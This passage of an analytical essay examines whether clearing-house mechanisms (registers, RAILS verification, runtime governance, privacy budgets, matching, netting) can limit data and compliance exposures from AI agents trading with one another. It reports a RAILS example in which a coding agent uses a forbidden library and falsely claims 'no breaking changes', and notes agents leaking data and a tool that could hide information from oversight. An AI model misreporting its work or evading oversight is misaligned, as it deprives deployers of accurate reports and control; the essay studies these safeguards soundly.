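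The theorem applies in full when review happens after the agent has acted, because someone who reads its logs the next morning cannot take back a diagnosis it has already sent. A reviewer who must approve the message first can stop it, and the software that Waghmare and Sufi tested uses this kind of review. Nagaraj and Lee accept that each deployer has to justify the assumption for its own system.

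Their example of a catastrophe, an irrevocable payment, is also an odd choice for an argument that capital cannot help, because the deployer could cover the payment from its reserves even if the recipient never returned the money. The argument is stronger for the leaked diagnosis, where neither the deployer nor the householder can buy back what was lost.

### Exchange rates inside the limits

Nagaraj and Lee decline to put a dollar value on a leaked record, but their method still requires a limit for each kind of harm. In a version with all three safeguards, they capped the data index at 2.5 and the compliance index at 2.8, then calculated the cheapest combination of safeguards that met every limit. They also calculated shadow prices, which measure how much a deployer would save by loosening each limit slightly. These were 0.48 units of safeguard cost per point on the data index and 0.30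 per point on the compliance index.

Dividing the savings from loosening each limit by one point gives an exchange rate between them. At the margin, loosening the data limit by one point saves as much as loosening the compliance limit by 1.6 points. A deployer that knows this and keeps both limits has judged how much the two harms matter relative to each other, even if it never puts a price on either.

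But the exchange rate reflects the cost of safeguards as well as the importance of the harms. In this example, review controls compliance breaches. If the cost of review halved, the compliance figure would fall to 0.15 and the exchange rate would rise to 3.2, even though leaks would be no worse. The shadow prices therefore do not measure how bad a leak is.

Measuring exposures without a common unit moves part of the trade-off into the choice of limits. It still makes a practical difference, because breaking fewer rules does not allow an agent to leak more data, whereas under a single monetary total it could.

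Nagaraj and Lee also want some limits to be absolute, so that no saving elsewhere can justify crossing them. Their example shows how hard such a limit is to express as a probability. They capped irreversible catastrophes at one per 1,000 sessions, which would allow 1,000 a year at a million sessions a year. Review alone kept the number to about 660. They conclude that the real safeguard is to make such actions impossible. In their solution, however, the financial limit determined how much prevention was needed. It required preventing 99.15% of catastrophes, while the cap alone would have required 90.37%.

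The result therefore depends heavily on who sets the limits. Nagaraj and Lee suggest that a firm's treasury should set the financial limit, its security or privacy office the data limit, and its compliance department the limit on rule violations. The board, the lawyers or a regulator would set the absolute limits. Unless a regulator intervenes, the householder on dialysis has no say in how much exposure of her data is acceptable.

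## What can a clearing house still do about exposures it cannot net?

Besides netting, a clearing house keeps records, sets terms for its members, decides when one of them has defaulted, and compensates the others. None of this requires two obligations to offset each other, so a clearing house for agents could do similar work for the household list, the cancelled booking and the two promises in the heat-pump order.

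| Function | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Registering | Reports of who holds which data and has made which promises | A list of whom to warn and which promises conflict |
| Setting standard terms | The uses and actions that the parties allow | A signed contract that software can check |
| Deciding | The contract and evidence of what happened | A finding on whether someone met a duty |
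| Compensating | A finding and an estimate of the loss | A payment |
| Holding back | A proposed action | Permission, refusal or delay |
| Limiting | A running total and a proposed transfer | Acceptance or refusal |

### Registers and standard terms

If the haulier passes the household list to a subcontractor and someone breaks into the subcontractor's computers, the manufacturer needs to know whose copy the intruder took. A register could show that 300 household records went from the manufacturer to the haulier and then to the subcontractor, without containing the records. It could also expose conflicting promises, because a haulier that promised exclusivity to two manufacturers would have two entries for the same district and month.

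A register depends on honest reports, but firms may gain by leaving things out. In *Pairwise Exchanges of Freely Replicable Goods with Negative Externalities*, Yang and Kandasamy (2026) study a central planner that arranges swaps of copied data between competitors. They prove that in some markets the planner cannot make honesty every firm's best strategy without leaving some mutually beneficial swaps undone. For example, a firm with many datasets can claim to have only a few. The planner may then send it a dataset it already has, which uses up a swap that a rival needed.

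Yang and Kandasamy avoid this problem by assuming that the planner knows what each firm holds. That is reasonable for patents, which are in public records, but nobody outside a firm can see what its agent has in memory.

With standard terms, agents would not have to negotiate each permission from scratch. Groups of firms that share data or patents often forbid recipients from passing them on, and enforce the ban with contracts and the threat of exclusion. A clearing house could impose the same rule on its members' agents.

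Attackers can also tamper with the terms. RAILS, the clearing system that de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan propose, turns a written request into a contract that software can check. Hidden instructions in the request could weaken that contract. To prevent this, the parties sign the finished version and can start from approved templates with minimum standards that they cannot lower. These safeguards do not help a deployer that signs without reading. If the agent misunderstood its deployer, every later check will compare its work with the wrong contract.

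### How RAILS decides whether an agent met its duty

RAILS is the most detailed design for clearing agents' obligations. It starts with an obligation record, which sets out the task, the forbidden actions, the test for success, the evidence required and what happens to the money. The record also sets a floor, the weakest grade of evidence that can justify a payment. The six grades are shown here with evidence the haulier might offer that it deleted the household list.

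| Grade | Source of the evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The agent's own statement | "We have deleted the list" |
| Signed | The same statement with the agent's digital signature | A signed message |
| Witness | A third party who was present | An auditor's signed note |
| Receipt | An outside system with no interest in the result | A storage company's record of the deletion |
| Attested | Protected hardware or a similarly secure system | A log from the secure server that ran the deletion |
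| Proof | A mathematical proof that a computation was correct | A proof that the deletion program ran as specified |

A signature shows who made a statement but not whether it is true. Witnesses and receipts both rank above signed statements, and they rank equally because they establish different things.

Several verifiers, including simple programs, language models and people, then examine the evidence. Each gives a verdict and declares which evidence it relied on, and RAILS ignores any verdict that relied on evidence below the floor. Oddly, this means a verifier can lose its vote by relying on more evidence. If the floor is "witness", a verifier that read only the auditor's note keeps its vote, but one that also relied on the storage company's receipt loses it, because a receipt does not rank at or above a witness.

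De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan illustrate the process with a company that hires a coding agent for $1,500 to stop its software charging customers twice. The agent posts $500 in collateral, and the floor for paying the fee is "attested". The agent fixes the fault but adds an outside software library without permission, then reports "no breaking changes".

One verifier, a language model, passes the work, but its output states that it relied on the self-report, so its verdict doesn't count. Of the other five verifiers, four pass the work and one detects the forbidden library. The decision is that the agent completed the task but broke the rules, causing a loss of $200. RAILS releases $1,300 of the fee, withholds $200 and keeps the $500 on hold for a 24-hour appeal period.

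The example is less reassuring than it looks. RAILS normally decides by weighted majority, and with equal weights the remaining verifiers would have passed the work four to one. The agent lost $200 only because the check for new libraries decided by itself whether the agent had broken the rules.

The system's main guarantee, called soundness, is that no financially significant payment goes ahead on evidence below the floor. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan acknowledge that the proof follows directly from their definitions. It also assumes that RAILS has graded the evidence correctly, that the verifiers are honest about what they relied on, and that the parties signed the floor they intended, but the verdict can be wrong even when all three assumptions hold.

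Even the best grades of evidence could not fully verify the deletion promise. The secure server's log can show that the haulier erased one file, but not that a dispatcher has no copy on a phone. The manufacturer's promise not to use the capacity figures in bargaining is even harder to check, because the evidence would have to show that the manufacturer never used them that way.

### What a provisional stage protects

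A RAILS payment is provisional until the evidence meets the required minimum, the verifiers are confident enough, any disagreements between them are resolved, and the appeal period has ended. The payment system must be able to reverse the payment until then.

The provisional stage therefore protects only what is still reversible, which is usually the money. RAILS divides an obligation into ten stages. The agent acts in the fifth, and the provisional payment comes in the ninth. If the manufacturer's agent mentions the dialysis in a message to the haulier, the haulier will have read it long before any payment is provisional. The clearing house could hold the €12,000 for a month, but that would not undo the disclosure.

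Some payments cannot be delayed. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan describe an agent that buys electricity from other agents during a surge in demand and settles each purchase immediately. They say RAILS can still detect a failure, assign fault and estimate the loss in this case, but it cannot prevent the bad payment.

RAILS does some of its work before the agent acts. It gives each obligation an exposure score based on six factors:

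- the agent's authority;
- the money at stake;
- the vagueness of the task;
- how irreversible the actions are;
- the agent's record;
- the sensitivity of the field.

A low score means one automatic check, instant payment and no collateral. The highest scores require several verifiers, a human arbiter, delayed payment and full collateral.

The standard version of the score is a weighted sum, so a low value on one factor can make up for a high value on another. Suppose each factor runs from 0 to 1 and all have equal weight. A message that reveals a diagnosis might score 1 for irreversibility, 1 for sensitivity and 0.1 for everything else:

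(1 + 1 + 4 × 0.1) / 6 = 0.4

An ordinary purchase that scores 0.4 on every factor gets the same result and so the same checks. The message's low monetary value has offset its irreversibility in the score, although the disclosure is no easier to undo. RAILS allows other formulas, and a deployer could use the highest of the six values instead of the sum.

### What the RAILS tests show

De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan tested RAILS on 180 invented cases in which an agent claimed to have finished a job. Nine language models judged the claims, first alone and then as verifiers within RAILS. In the group of cases where the only evidence was the agent's own report, the models working alone approved between 0% and 96.7% of the defective jobs, with Gemini 2.5 Pro approving 43.3% and Mistral Large 86.7%. Within RAILS, none of the nine models approved any of these defective jobs.

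RAILS achieved the zero by refusing to accept self-reports, not by spotting defects. Thirty of the cases had matched honest and defective versions with identical wording, so no model approved the honest versions more often than the defective ones. With a fixed floor of "attested", RAILS approved no honest work on this kind of evidence. When the evidence was an attested log that named the failing tests, every model rejected the defective work without help from RAILS.

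Refusing all weakly supported work would make the system unusable, so another test set the minimum standard of evidence according to the money at stake. In a simulated market with obligations worth between $1 and $100,000, this let 40.7% of the work through, while obligations accounting for 99.9% of the money still required attested evidence or better.

Those two figures depend heavily on the simulated market, which contained as many obligations between $1 and $10 as between $10,000 and $100,000. In such a market, 40% of obligations are worth less than $100, but they make up only 0.1% of the total value. A cut-off at about $100 would therefore produce almost the same result. It would also give a €40 delivery the lightest check, even if the delivery note included a diagnosis.

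In the largest test, which simulated about 1.23 million events under attack, no payment broke the floor rule. But the test made better forgeries harder to catch, and a forgery that escapes detection has a high grade, so paying out on it does not break the rule. Dishonest verifiers were always caught, after a median of about 547 rounds when RAILS audited 2% of them and about 46 when it audited 40%.

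These tests show that the software follows its own rules. They used only synthetic data, and de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan leave tests on real transactions between agents for later.

### Paying compensation

Once a clearing house has decided who was at fault and how large the loss was, it can arrange compensation, as the Agentic Risk Standard does for misdirected payments. In a traditional clearing house, the money comes first from the defaulting member's collateral and then from a shared fund. RAILS determines what each party owes but leaves other institutions to hold the money. The soundness property does not guarantee that the collateral will cover the loss.

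Compensation has the same weaknesses here as under the Agentic Risk Standard. The householder on dialysis did not sign the obligation record, so any payment might go to the manufacturer.

### Stopping an action before it takes effect

Holding back an action can prevent harm that would otherwise have to be compensated. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes software that checks an agent's plans and actions at seven points. The software can allow an action, refuse it, pause it, refer it to a person, reduce the agent's permissions, change the action's details, defer the action until a condition is met, or roll it back. Only rolling back requires the action to be reversible.

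In the heat-pump order, the software could have deferred cancelling the standing booking until the manufacturer confirmed it. This would have caused a short delay, but the second haulier would not have sold the space.

A clearing house can also withdraw an agent's permission to do something, such as email outsiders, once the agent has read confidential data in the same session, as Waghmare and Sufi's software does. When one agent delegates to another, the second can never have more authority than the first. If the manufacturer may not share medical details, no agent further down the chain may share them either.

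Tallam has measured only the part of the software that applies the rules. That part took less than ten microseconds per decision and restricted delegated permissions correctly in every trial, so speed is unlikely to be the obstacle. Tallam has not tested the whole system with live agents, so nobody knows how many harmful actions it would stop or how much useful work it would block.

A further difficulty is that a clearing house can hold back only what passes through it. Deployers would have to route their agents' messages and actions through its systems or run its software on their own systems. If the clearing house ran the software itself, it would have to read the sentence about dialysis to catch it. Encryption would keep the message private but would also prevent the clearing house from checking it.

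### A limit of 5,000 records

A clearing house can limit exposure without judging each message. Suppose its rules allow an agent to hold at most 5,000 personal records from other agents. One agent has received 3,000 and sent out 4,000 of its deployer's own. It can still accept:

5,000 − 3,000 = 2,000 records

The 4,000 records it sent do not free any room. They were copies, so sending them removed nothing from the agent's memory, and they now count towards the recipients' limits. If the clearing house netted the two figures, it would calculate:

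5,000 − (3,000 − 4,000) = 6,000 records

The agent could then accept another 6,000 records and hold 9,000 from other agents, while its netted total was exactly at its limit of 5,000.

Deleting records is different from sending them. If the agent deletes 1,000 of the records it received and the clearing house accepts the evidence, it holds 2,000 and has room for 3,000. Freeing that room makes sense if the aim is to limit what a thief could steal from the agent today, but not if the aim is to limit how much the agent ever learns. Privacy budgets in differential privacy cannot be freed either, because any part assigned to a task is "consumed forever", according to *Privacy Budget Scheduling* (2021).

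Systems for human analysts already enforce limits of this kind. *LinkedIn's Audience Engagements API* (2020) describes a service that gives each analyst a privacy budget for a set period and deducts every query from it, whichever data centre answers it. An analyst cannot restore any of the budget by supplying data.

The LinkedIn system assumes that analysts do not pool their answers. That assumption would be risky for agents, because a deployer could run ten of them, each with a limit of 5,000 records, and collect 50,000. The limit should therefore apply to the deployer. *Cohere* (2023), a system for managing privacy budgets across a large organisation, goes further and recommends one budget for all applications, because separate budgets are safe only if their users don't collude.

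But a shared limit can itself leak information. *Big Bird* (2025) describes a case in which users ask more questions when a hidden value is high. The shared limit is then more likely to be reached, so the next user can infer something about that value from a refusal. For example, if insurers' agents ask follow-up questions only when a customer list includes people with serious illnesses, an agent that finds the limit has been reached can guess that the list includes such people. The extra leakage can grow in proportion to the number of users who share the limit.

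A count also treats delivery dates and diagnoses alike, so a clearing house would need separate limits for different kinds of data.

### Sending an answer instead of the records

The agent in the example has room for 2,000 more records. Suppose a manufacturer offers it 2,500 household records so that it can work out how many two-person crews to hire. The transfer would exceed its limit, but the agent needs only the number of homes with stairs. The manufacturer's agent can count them and reply "1,140". The receiving agent can then plan its hiring while still holding only 3,000 records.

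Sending the answer instead of the 2,500 records reduces the exposure while keeping the same commercial result, which is what people might hope to get from netting. The exposure is smaller because the records never leave the manufacturer, not because other records went the opposite way.

The drivers will eventually need addresses. If they make 50 deliveries a day, the manufacturer's agent can send 50 addresses each morning, and the haulier can delete them each night. A thief who broke in on any one day would then find only 50 addresses, though the haulier would still see all 2,500 over 50 working days.

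*AgentCrypt* (Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that lets one agent calculate an answer from private data and send it to another party. Software outside the agent's control encrypts the answer, so an agent's mistake does not expose the data. In one example, an assistant asked for the salary of an employee called Aron fetches Aaron's by mistake. Aron's manager receives the message but cannot read it, because only Aaron's manager has the key.

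They tested the system on 914 invented scenarios, including attempts to trick or impersonate agents. The agents reasoned correctly in at least 84% of the scenarios, and the data stayed private in all of them. This is more direct evidence than there is for RAILS or Tallam's design, because agents carried out the tasks. But the guarantee covers only data labelled as private, so it would not protect a note about dialysis in an unlabelled "delivery comments" field.

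An answer can also reveal the data used to produce it. Karthikeyan and colleagues give the example of Alice, who may see her own salary and Bob's but not Charlie's. She asks for her own salary if Charlie earns more than $100,000, and for Bob's otherwise. She can then tell whether Charlie earns more than $100,000 by which salary she receives. AgentCrypt therefore encrypts an answer so that only someone entitled to see all the data used to produce it can read it.

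That rule would also block many harmless statistics, such as the average revenue of an industry, so AgentCrypt makes exceptions for approved calculations. Those exceptions need limits too, because someone could subtract one total from another, as with the employer's cancer counts.

*Minim* (2026) applies the same idea to a single agent. Many agents run on a company's remote model, and Minim removes unnecessary details from what the agent sees before sending it there. The paper presents this as one safeguard among several and warns that people could also use it to hide information from oversight.

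### Matching without cancelling

A central body can also be useful when nothing is interchangeable and every delivery has to take place. Kidney exchange is the best-known example. Barkel, Colley and colleagues (2025) report in *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange* that about 40% of people who offer a kidney to a particular patient are medically incompatible with that patient. Two such patients may each be able to receive a kidney from the other's donor, and three or more patient-donor pairs can exchange kidneys in a cycle.

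Roth, Sönmez and Ünver (2004), in *Kidney Exchange*, adapted a method called top trading cycles to find such matches. In its simplest form:

1. Each patient points to the available kidney that suits them best, and each kidney points to the patient its donor came to help.
2. Following the arrows always leads to at least one cycle. Each patient in the cycle receives the kidney they pointed to.
3. Those patients and kidneys leave the pool, and the others point again.

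The full version of the method also lets a patient trade a donor's kidney for priority on the waiting list for kidneys from deceased donors. In a simulation with 100 patient-donor pairs, about 55% of the living donors' kidneys were used when nobody could exchange. Swaps between two pairs raised this to 73.5%, and the full method raised it to between 88% and 89.5%.

Agents could arrange a similar cycle. Suppose a manufacturer needs a lorry with a tail lift on 14 March, a haulier needs a secure bay for a loaded trailer on 13 March, and a warehouse firm needs an engineer to repair its heat pump. No two of them can make a direct swap, but a clearing house that sees all three requests can match them:

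- The haulier provides the lorry for the manufacturer.
- The manufacturer sends an engineer to the warehouse firm.
- The warehouse firm provides the bay for the haulier.

All three deliveries in this cycle must happen, because cancelling them would leave the manufacturer without a lorry, the haulier without a bay and the warehouse without heating. Cancelling the loop worked in the four-firm market because the 5 units would have ended up where they started.

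Matching doesn't remove the risk that somebody fails to deliver. Hospitals usually perform all the operations in a cycle at the same time, because a donor might withdraw once their own patient has a kidney. Fleischman and Buchman have a similar rule for money, under which all the debts in a loop cancel together or none does. The three firms cannot act at the same time, because the haulier needs the bay the day before the manufacturer needs the lorry. The warehouse firm would have to provide the bay before the haulier provides the lorry, so the clearing house might ask the haulier for collateral.

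Longer cycles are also more fragile, since one illness or failed medical test can stop every transplant in the cycle. Many kidney programmes therefore limit how long a cycle can be. *Improving Policy-Constrained Kidney Exchange via Pre-Screening* (2020) reports an estimate that about 85% of the transplants planned by one American exchange in 2019 failed. It proposes asking some patients and donors, before the plan is fixed, whether they would accept a match, and AI agents could answer such questions in seconds.

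Kidney exchange is especially valuable because buying a kidney is illegal in most places. Matching would help the three firms less because they could pay for what they need. Matching may be more useful for data that its owners refuse to sell. *Data Exchange Markets via Utility Balancing* (2024) proposes a central body that arranges swaps so that each participant gives others as much benefit as it receives, although no transfer cancels another.

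Data swaps can also harm firms that take no part in them. In Yang and Kandasamy's model, a firm gains 1 for each new dataset it receives and loses β for each one that a competitor receives, where β measures how closely they compete. Suppose four firms each hold one dataset and β is 0.4 for every pair. When two of them swap, each gains 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, while each of the other two loses 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8.

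If all six possible pairs swap, every firm receives three new datasets and its competitors receive nine between them. Each firm's overall result is:

3 − (0.4 × 9) = −0.6

All four firms would have been better off if nobody had swapped anything, even though every swap benefited both firms that made it.

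## What new exposures does a clearing house create?

When a clearing house nets the money in the heat-pump order, it collects €10,000 from the manufacturer and pays €10,000 to the haulier, so its own net position is zero. If it also relays the agents' messages, so that it can check them and settle disputes, it passes on the list of 300 households too, but it still has every name and address afterwards.

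### One more recipient

Suppose 500 manufacturers each send a list of 300 households to a different haulier, and no household is on two lists. A thief who breaks into one haulier's computers gets 300 records. If the clearing house relays every list and keeps copies, a thief who breaks into its computers gets all 150,000.

Better security at the clearing house helps less than one might expect, because the hauliers still need their lists. If each haulier has a 1% chance of a break-in each year and the clearing house has a 0.1% chance, the expected number of stolen records is:

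- 500 × 300 × 1% = 1,500 a year from the hauliers;
- 150,000 × 0.1% = 150 a year from the clearing house.

The average rises by only a tenth, but the largest possible theft from a single firm is 500 times as big.

Financial clearing houses work with much less information. Members registering a privately negotiated trade with SGX's clearing house in Singapore must supply the contract type, expiry month, quantity, price, clearing members and account numbers. They do not send the negotiations that led to the trade. Even so, a rival who saw a similar entry for the heat-pump order, with 300 deliveries for €12,000, could work out that the haulier charges €40 a delivery.

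Authorities may also want the data. *Private Law and the Public Sector's Central Counterparty Prescription* (Braithwaite, 2011) lists the ability to collect market information as a benefit of central clearing. The American reforms after the 2008 financial crisis let regulators require clearing houses to hand over such information. If a clearing house for agents stored their messages, a regulator or court might be able to demand those too.

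Institutions related to clearing houses have had security failures. In 2021, the security firm CyberX9 reported a flaw at a subsidiary of CDSL, one of India's two securities depositories, that had exposed personal and financial details of about 44 million investors. The subsidiary keeps investors' identity records, which netting does not require. In 2023, a ransomware attack on ION, which supplies software for cleared derivatives, forced some brokers to process trades by hand. Neither company is a clearing house, so these cases do not show how often clearing houses leak data.

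### Sending less to the centre

A clearing house can do some of its work without seeing the agents' messages.

| What the clearing house receives | What it can do | What a thief could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Every message | Check messages and judge disputes | Addresses, diagnoses and capacity figures |
| Each debt and the firms' names | Find loops and net the debts | Who deals with whom, and for how much |
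| Each firm's net position | Collect and pay the balances | How much each firm owes or is owed overall |
| A digital fingerprint of each message | Confirm later that nobody has altered a message | Anything short or predictable enough to guess |

Relaying every message is the riskiest option. El Yagoubi and colleagues found leaks in the internal messages of most runs when a coordinator passed work between agents.

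Net positions reveal much less, but they are harder to check. In the four-firm market, the firms could report only −15, +5, +20 and −10, which add up to zero. If firm i claimed −25 instead of −15, the total would be −10. The clearing house would know that somebody had misreported, but not who. To find out, it would have to see the individual debts, or each firm would have to prove mathematically that its net position matched IOUs its partners had signed, which can be done without revealing the debts.

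A digital fingerprint, or hash, is a short string that a program calculates from a message. Nobody can calculate the message from the hash, but anyone can guess a message, hash it and compare the results. Hashing each mobile number in a list separately offers little protection, because a computer can try a billion numbers in seconds. The sender can prevent such guessing by adding a long random string to the message before hashing it and keeping the string secret.

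Proofs and fingerprints protect the data only from the clearing house and anyone who breaks into it, so the manufacturer's agent could still tell the haulier about the dialysis.

### Paying in full after a leak

Suppose the haulier's agent sends the household list to a marketing firm before the month ends. The manufacturer spends €4,000 on warning the householders, and the haulier accepts that it owes this sum. Without a clearing house, the manufacturer can deduct the €4,000 along with its €2,000 refund:

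12,000 − 2,000 − 4,000 = €6,000

When there is a clearing house, novation has already made it the counterparty for both the carriage fee and the refund, so the manufacturer owes it €10,000. The manufacturer's €4,000 claim over the leak is against the haulier, so it fails the same-parties test and cannot be set off against that debt. The manufacturer must pay the €10,000 and claim the €4,000 from the haulier.

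If the haulier pays, the manufacturer ends up in the same position, only later. But if the haulier becomes insolvent and its creditors receive 25% of what it owes them, the manufacturer recovers €1,000, and the order costs it €9,000 instead of €6,000. The clearing house protects the haulier against the manufacturer's failure, but it also gives the manufacturer a €4,000 exposure to the haulier that set-off would have removed.

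### What clearing rules do to the complaint

Existing clearing rules leave little room for withholding payment. Under HKEX's *OTC Clear Clearing Rules*, which govern a derivatives clearing house in Hong Kong, the contracts that replace a trade on registration stay in force even if one of the original parties failed to perform or the original trade was invalid. The clearing house can cancel contracts on certain listed grounds, such as finding that it should have rejected the trade, but a member's complaint about its trading partner is not one of them.

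Orient Futures' *Disclosures Terms and other matters relating to Clearing on Asia Pacific Clear* (2025) requires parties to certain deliverable contracts to make deposits and other payments "without any set-off or withholding". But the *General Regulations* (2020) of LCH, a large London clearing house, let a member use set-off when it ends its contracts under one of the rules. The member may include sums not yet fixed, which is more generous than UNIDROIT's ordinary rule. However, the sums must be due between the member and the clearing house, so the manufacturer's claim against the haulier would not count.

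This strictness protects parties that did not cause the harm. Take the example in which i owes j $1 and j owes k $1. If i could withhold its dollar from the clearing house because j had leaked i's data, either k would go unpaid or the clearing house would have to find the dollar elsewhere, while j, which caused the harm, would lose nothing.

### Does the manufacturer keep a separate claim?

The manufacturer loses the right to withhold payment, but it can still sue if the promise to protect the list is in a separate agreement that nobody sends to the clearing house. Its right to sue is less certain if the promise is in the contract that novation replaces.

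Braithwaite describes novation as a "clean break" that leaves no rights or obligations between the original parties. HKEX's rules discharge the original trade except for amounts already due and unpaid before registration. If the haulier leaked the household list before registration and nobody had yet settled the amount of damages, the manufacturer might struggle to show that any amount was already due. The two replacement contracts copy the trade's economic terms, which may not include a promise to delete the list.

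At some clearing houses, the two traders never have a contract with each other. The Chicago Fed's *Understanding Derivatives* (2013) calls this arrangement an open offer, in which the clearing house becomes the counterparty to both buyer and seller at the moment they agree. If two agents traded this way, their deployers would need a separate contract for any promise to each other about data.

The parties can sign away even a separate claim. The Hedge Fund Journal's *derivatives clearing* criticises standard European documents under which a client gives up part of its claim if the firm that clears its trades defaults. In its example, the defaulting firm avoids liability for $10 of losses it caused the client and passes on another $25 of losses that its default caused the clearing house.

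An American statute on clearing organisations, *12 USC 4404* (OpenJurist), limits a failed member's claims against other members to its net entitlement. The limit concerns payments under netting contracts, so it probably would not bar a claim for leaked data, but a deployer would want a lawyer to check.

The householders are better off than the manufacturer in one respect. They never agreed to novation, so it cannot discharge their rights against either firm.

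Deployers can protect the manufacturer's claim by keeping promises about data out of the cleared contract and stating that those promises survive novation. They can also use a deposit to replace the lost right to withhold payment. If the haulier left €4,000 with an escrow agent until it had deleted the list, the manufacturer could pay the clearing house in full and still recover its costs after a leak. Deployers could also send the debt for clearing only after delivery and a period for complaints, though the haulier would then bear the risk that the manufacturer fails in the meantime.

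### Breaking up a pair's netting

Two firms may owe each other several kinds of debt that mostly cancel out. Moving only one kind to a clearing house can stop them from offsetting each other, as in the €4,000 example.

Suppose the clearing house accepts carriage fees but not refunds. The manufacturer owes the clearing house €12,000 in fees and has a €2,000 refund claim on the haulier. If the haulier fails, the manufacturer must still pay the €12,000 and may recover little of the €2,000. Before clearing, it would have deducted the refund from the fees and paid €10,000.

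A clearing house can make up for this by netting each firm's fees across all its partners. *Does a Central Clearing Counterparty Reduce Counterparty Risk?* (Duffie and Zhu, 2011) shows when the gain outweighs the loss. Suppose N firms all trade with one another in K classes of contract. The balance between each pair of firms in each class is independent of all the others and follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, so it is equally likely to favour either firm.

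A firm loses money on a partner's default only if the balance is in the firm's favour, so its expected exposure on one balance is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. Adding n independent balances multiplies the standard deviation by √n. A firm's total expected exposure is therefore:

- without a clearing house: (N − 1) × 0.4σ × √K
- with one class cleared: (N − 1) × 0.4σ × √(K − 1) + 0.4σ × √(N − 1)

In the second line, the first term is the exposure to partners in the remaining classes, and the second is the exposure to the clearing house. Clearing helps if the second line is smaller than the first. Dividing both by 0.4σ(N − 1) gives:

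√(K − 1) + 1/√(N − 1) < √K

Subtracting 1/√(N − 1) from both sides, squaring and simplifying gives:

K < N² / (4(N − 1))

With six firms, the right-hand side is 36/20 = 1.8, so clearing one of two classes increases exposure. With seven firms, it is 49/24 ≈ 2.04, so clearing one of the two slightly reduces exposure. Clearing one class reduces exposure only with at least 11 firms if there are three classes, 19 if there are five, and 39 if there are ten.

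The next table gives each firm's expected exposure with two classes and σ = €1,000.

| Firms | No clearing house | One class cleared | Each class at its own clearing house | Both classes at one clearing house |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | €2,821 | €2,887 | €1,784 | €1,262 |
| 7 | €3,385 | €3,371 | €1,954 | €1,382 |
| 20 | €10,720 | €9,319 | €3,478 | €2,459 |

With seven firms, the benefit of clearing one class is only €14. The benefit is much larger when a single clearing house handles both classes. Duffie and Zhu found that splitting classes between clearing houses always leaves more exposure than clearing them together in one.

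### Refunds, hubs and small firms

The threshold of seven depends on the two classes being independent. If their balances have a correlation of ρ, clearing one of them helps when:

√(2 + 2ρ) − 1 > 1/√(N − 1)

At ρ = 0.5, three firms are enough. At ρ = −0.5, the left-hand side is zero, so clearing one class doesn't help however many firms join. Fees and refunds may well be negatively correlated, because a haulier that carries more for a manufacturer is owed more in fees and probably owes more in refunds. Clearing the fees alone would then separate debts that offset each other particularly well.

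By the same arithmetic, a firm with two independent classes needs at least six partners before clearing one class reduces its exposure. Clearing would leave a manufacturer that uses only two hauliers worse off, even in a market with thousands of firms.

Real markets often have a few well-connected firms and many small ones. Garratt and Zimmerman's *Does central clearing reduce counterparty risk in realistic financial networks?* extends the analysis to such networks. When a few dealers trade many classes, clearing one class raises both the average exposure and its variance. In some other cases the average rises but the variance falls, so a firm that fears unusually large losses might still prefer clearing. FindKnowDo's *NY Fed Releases Paper Regarding Central Clearing (with Lofchie Comment)* reports that in large networks dominated by a few hubs, clearing would "always worsen" average netting.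 A market in which many small deployers deal with a few big platforms could have a similar structure.

All these results concern exposures that can be netted, so K includes agreed payments for data leaks but not the leaks themselves. Duffie and Zhu's result is therefore a reason to clear those payments together with fees and refunds. But a clearing house that handled disputed claims over leaks would need evidence of what had leaked, and might have to read the data that a payments-only design keeps from it.

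### Small balances and more dealing

Netting might also encourage firms to deal more, and so to disclose more. Suppose a manufacturer and a haulier cap the unpaid bills between them at €10,000. Each order is worth €1,000 and involves sending 25 addresses. If the cap applies to gross debts, they can have ten orders open at once, which disclose 250 addresses.

Now suppose the haulier also buys heat pumps for customers of its own, and the limit applies to the net balance. The two firms could have 100 orders open in one direction and 95 in the other:

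| | Gross limit | Net limit |
|---|---|---|
| Open orders | 10 | 195 |
| Balance that counts towards the limit | €10,000 | €5,000 |
| Addresses sent | 250 | 4,875 |

The balance has halved, but the firms have sent 19.5 times as many addresses, so the lower balance does not mean the relationship has become safer.

The BIS experts warned that, under position netting, net figures can be mistaken for true exposure. Binding netting removes that problem for money but not for data such as the addresses, however sound the netting contract is.

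The claim that netting would increase disclosure between agents is an inference, not a finding. It assumes that credit limits are what stop firms from dealing more, and often they are not. A manufacturer with 300 heat pumps to deliver will not order 600 deliveries just because its balance is low. A clearing house may also demand collateral, which makes dealing more expensive.

Experience in finance does not settle whether netting increases gross dealing. Braithwaite cites European Central Bank figures showing that the market for credit default swaps grew by 900% in the three years to the end of 2007, to $58 trillion in gross contracts. The main push to clear these swaps centrally came only after the financial crisis, so gross dealing can grow this much without a clearing house. However, dealers could already net with one another in pairs, so netting may still have contributed to the growth.

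A clearing house for agents could test whether joining leads firms to disclose more by admitting them in stages. It would compare the change in the number of records each firm sends after joining with the change over the same period among firms still waiting. If disclosure rose, a limit on the gross number of records would restrain it. A lower limit on the net balance might only lead firms to match their orders more closely, without sending fewer records.
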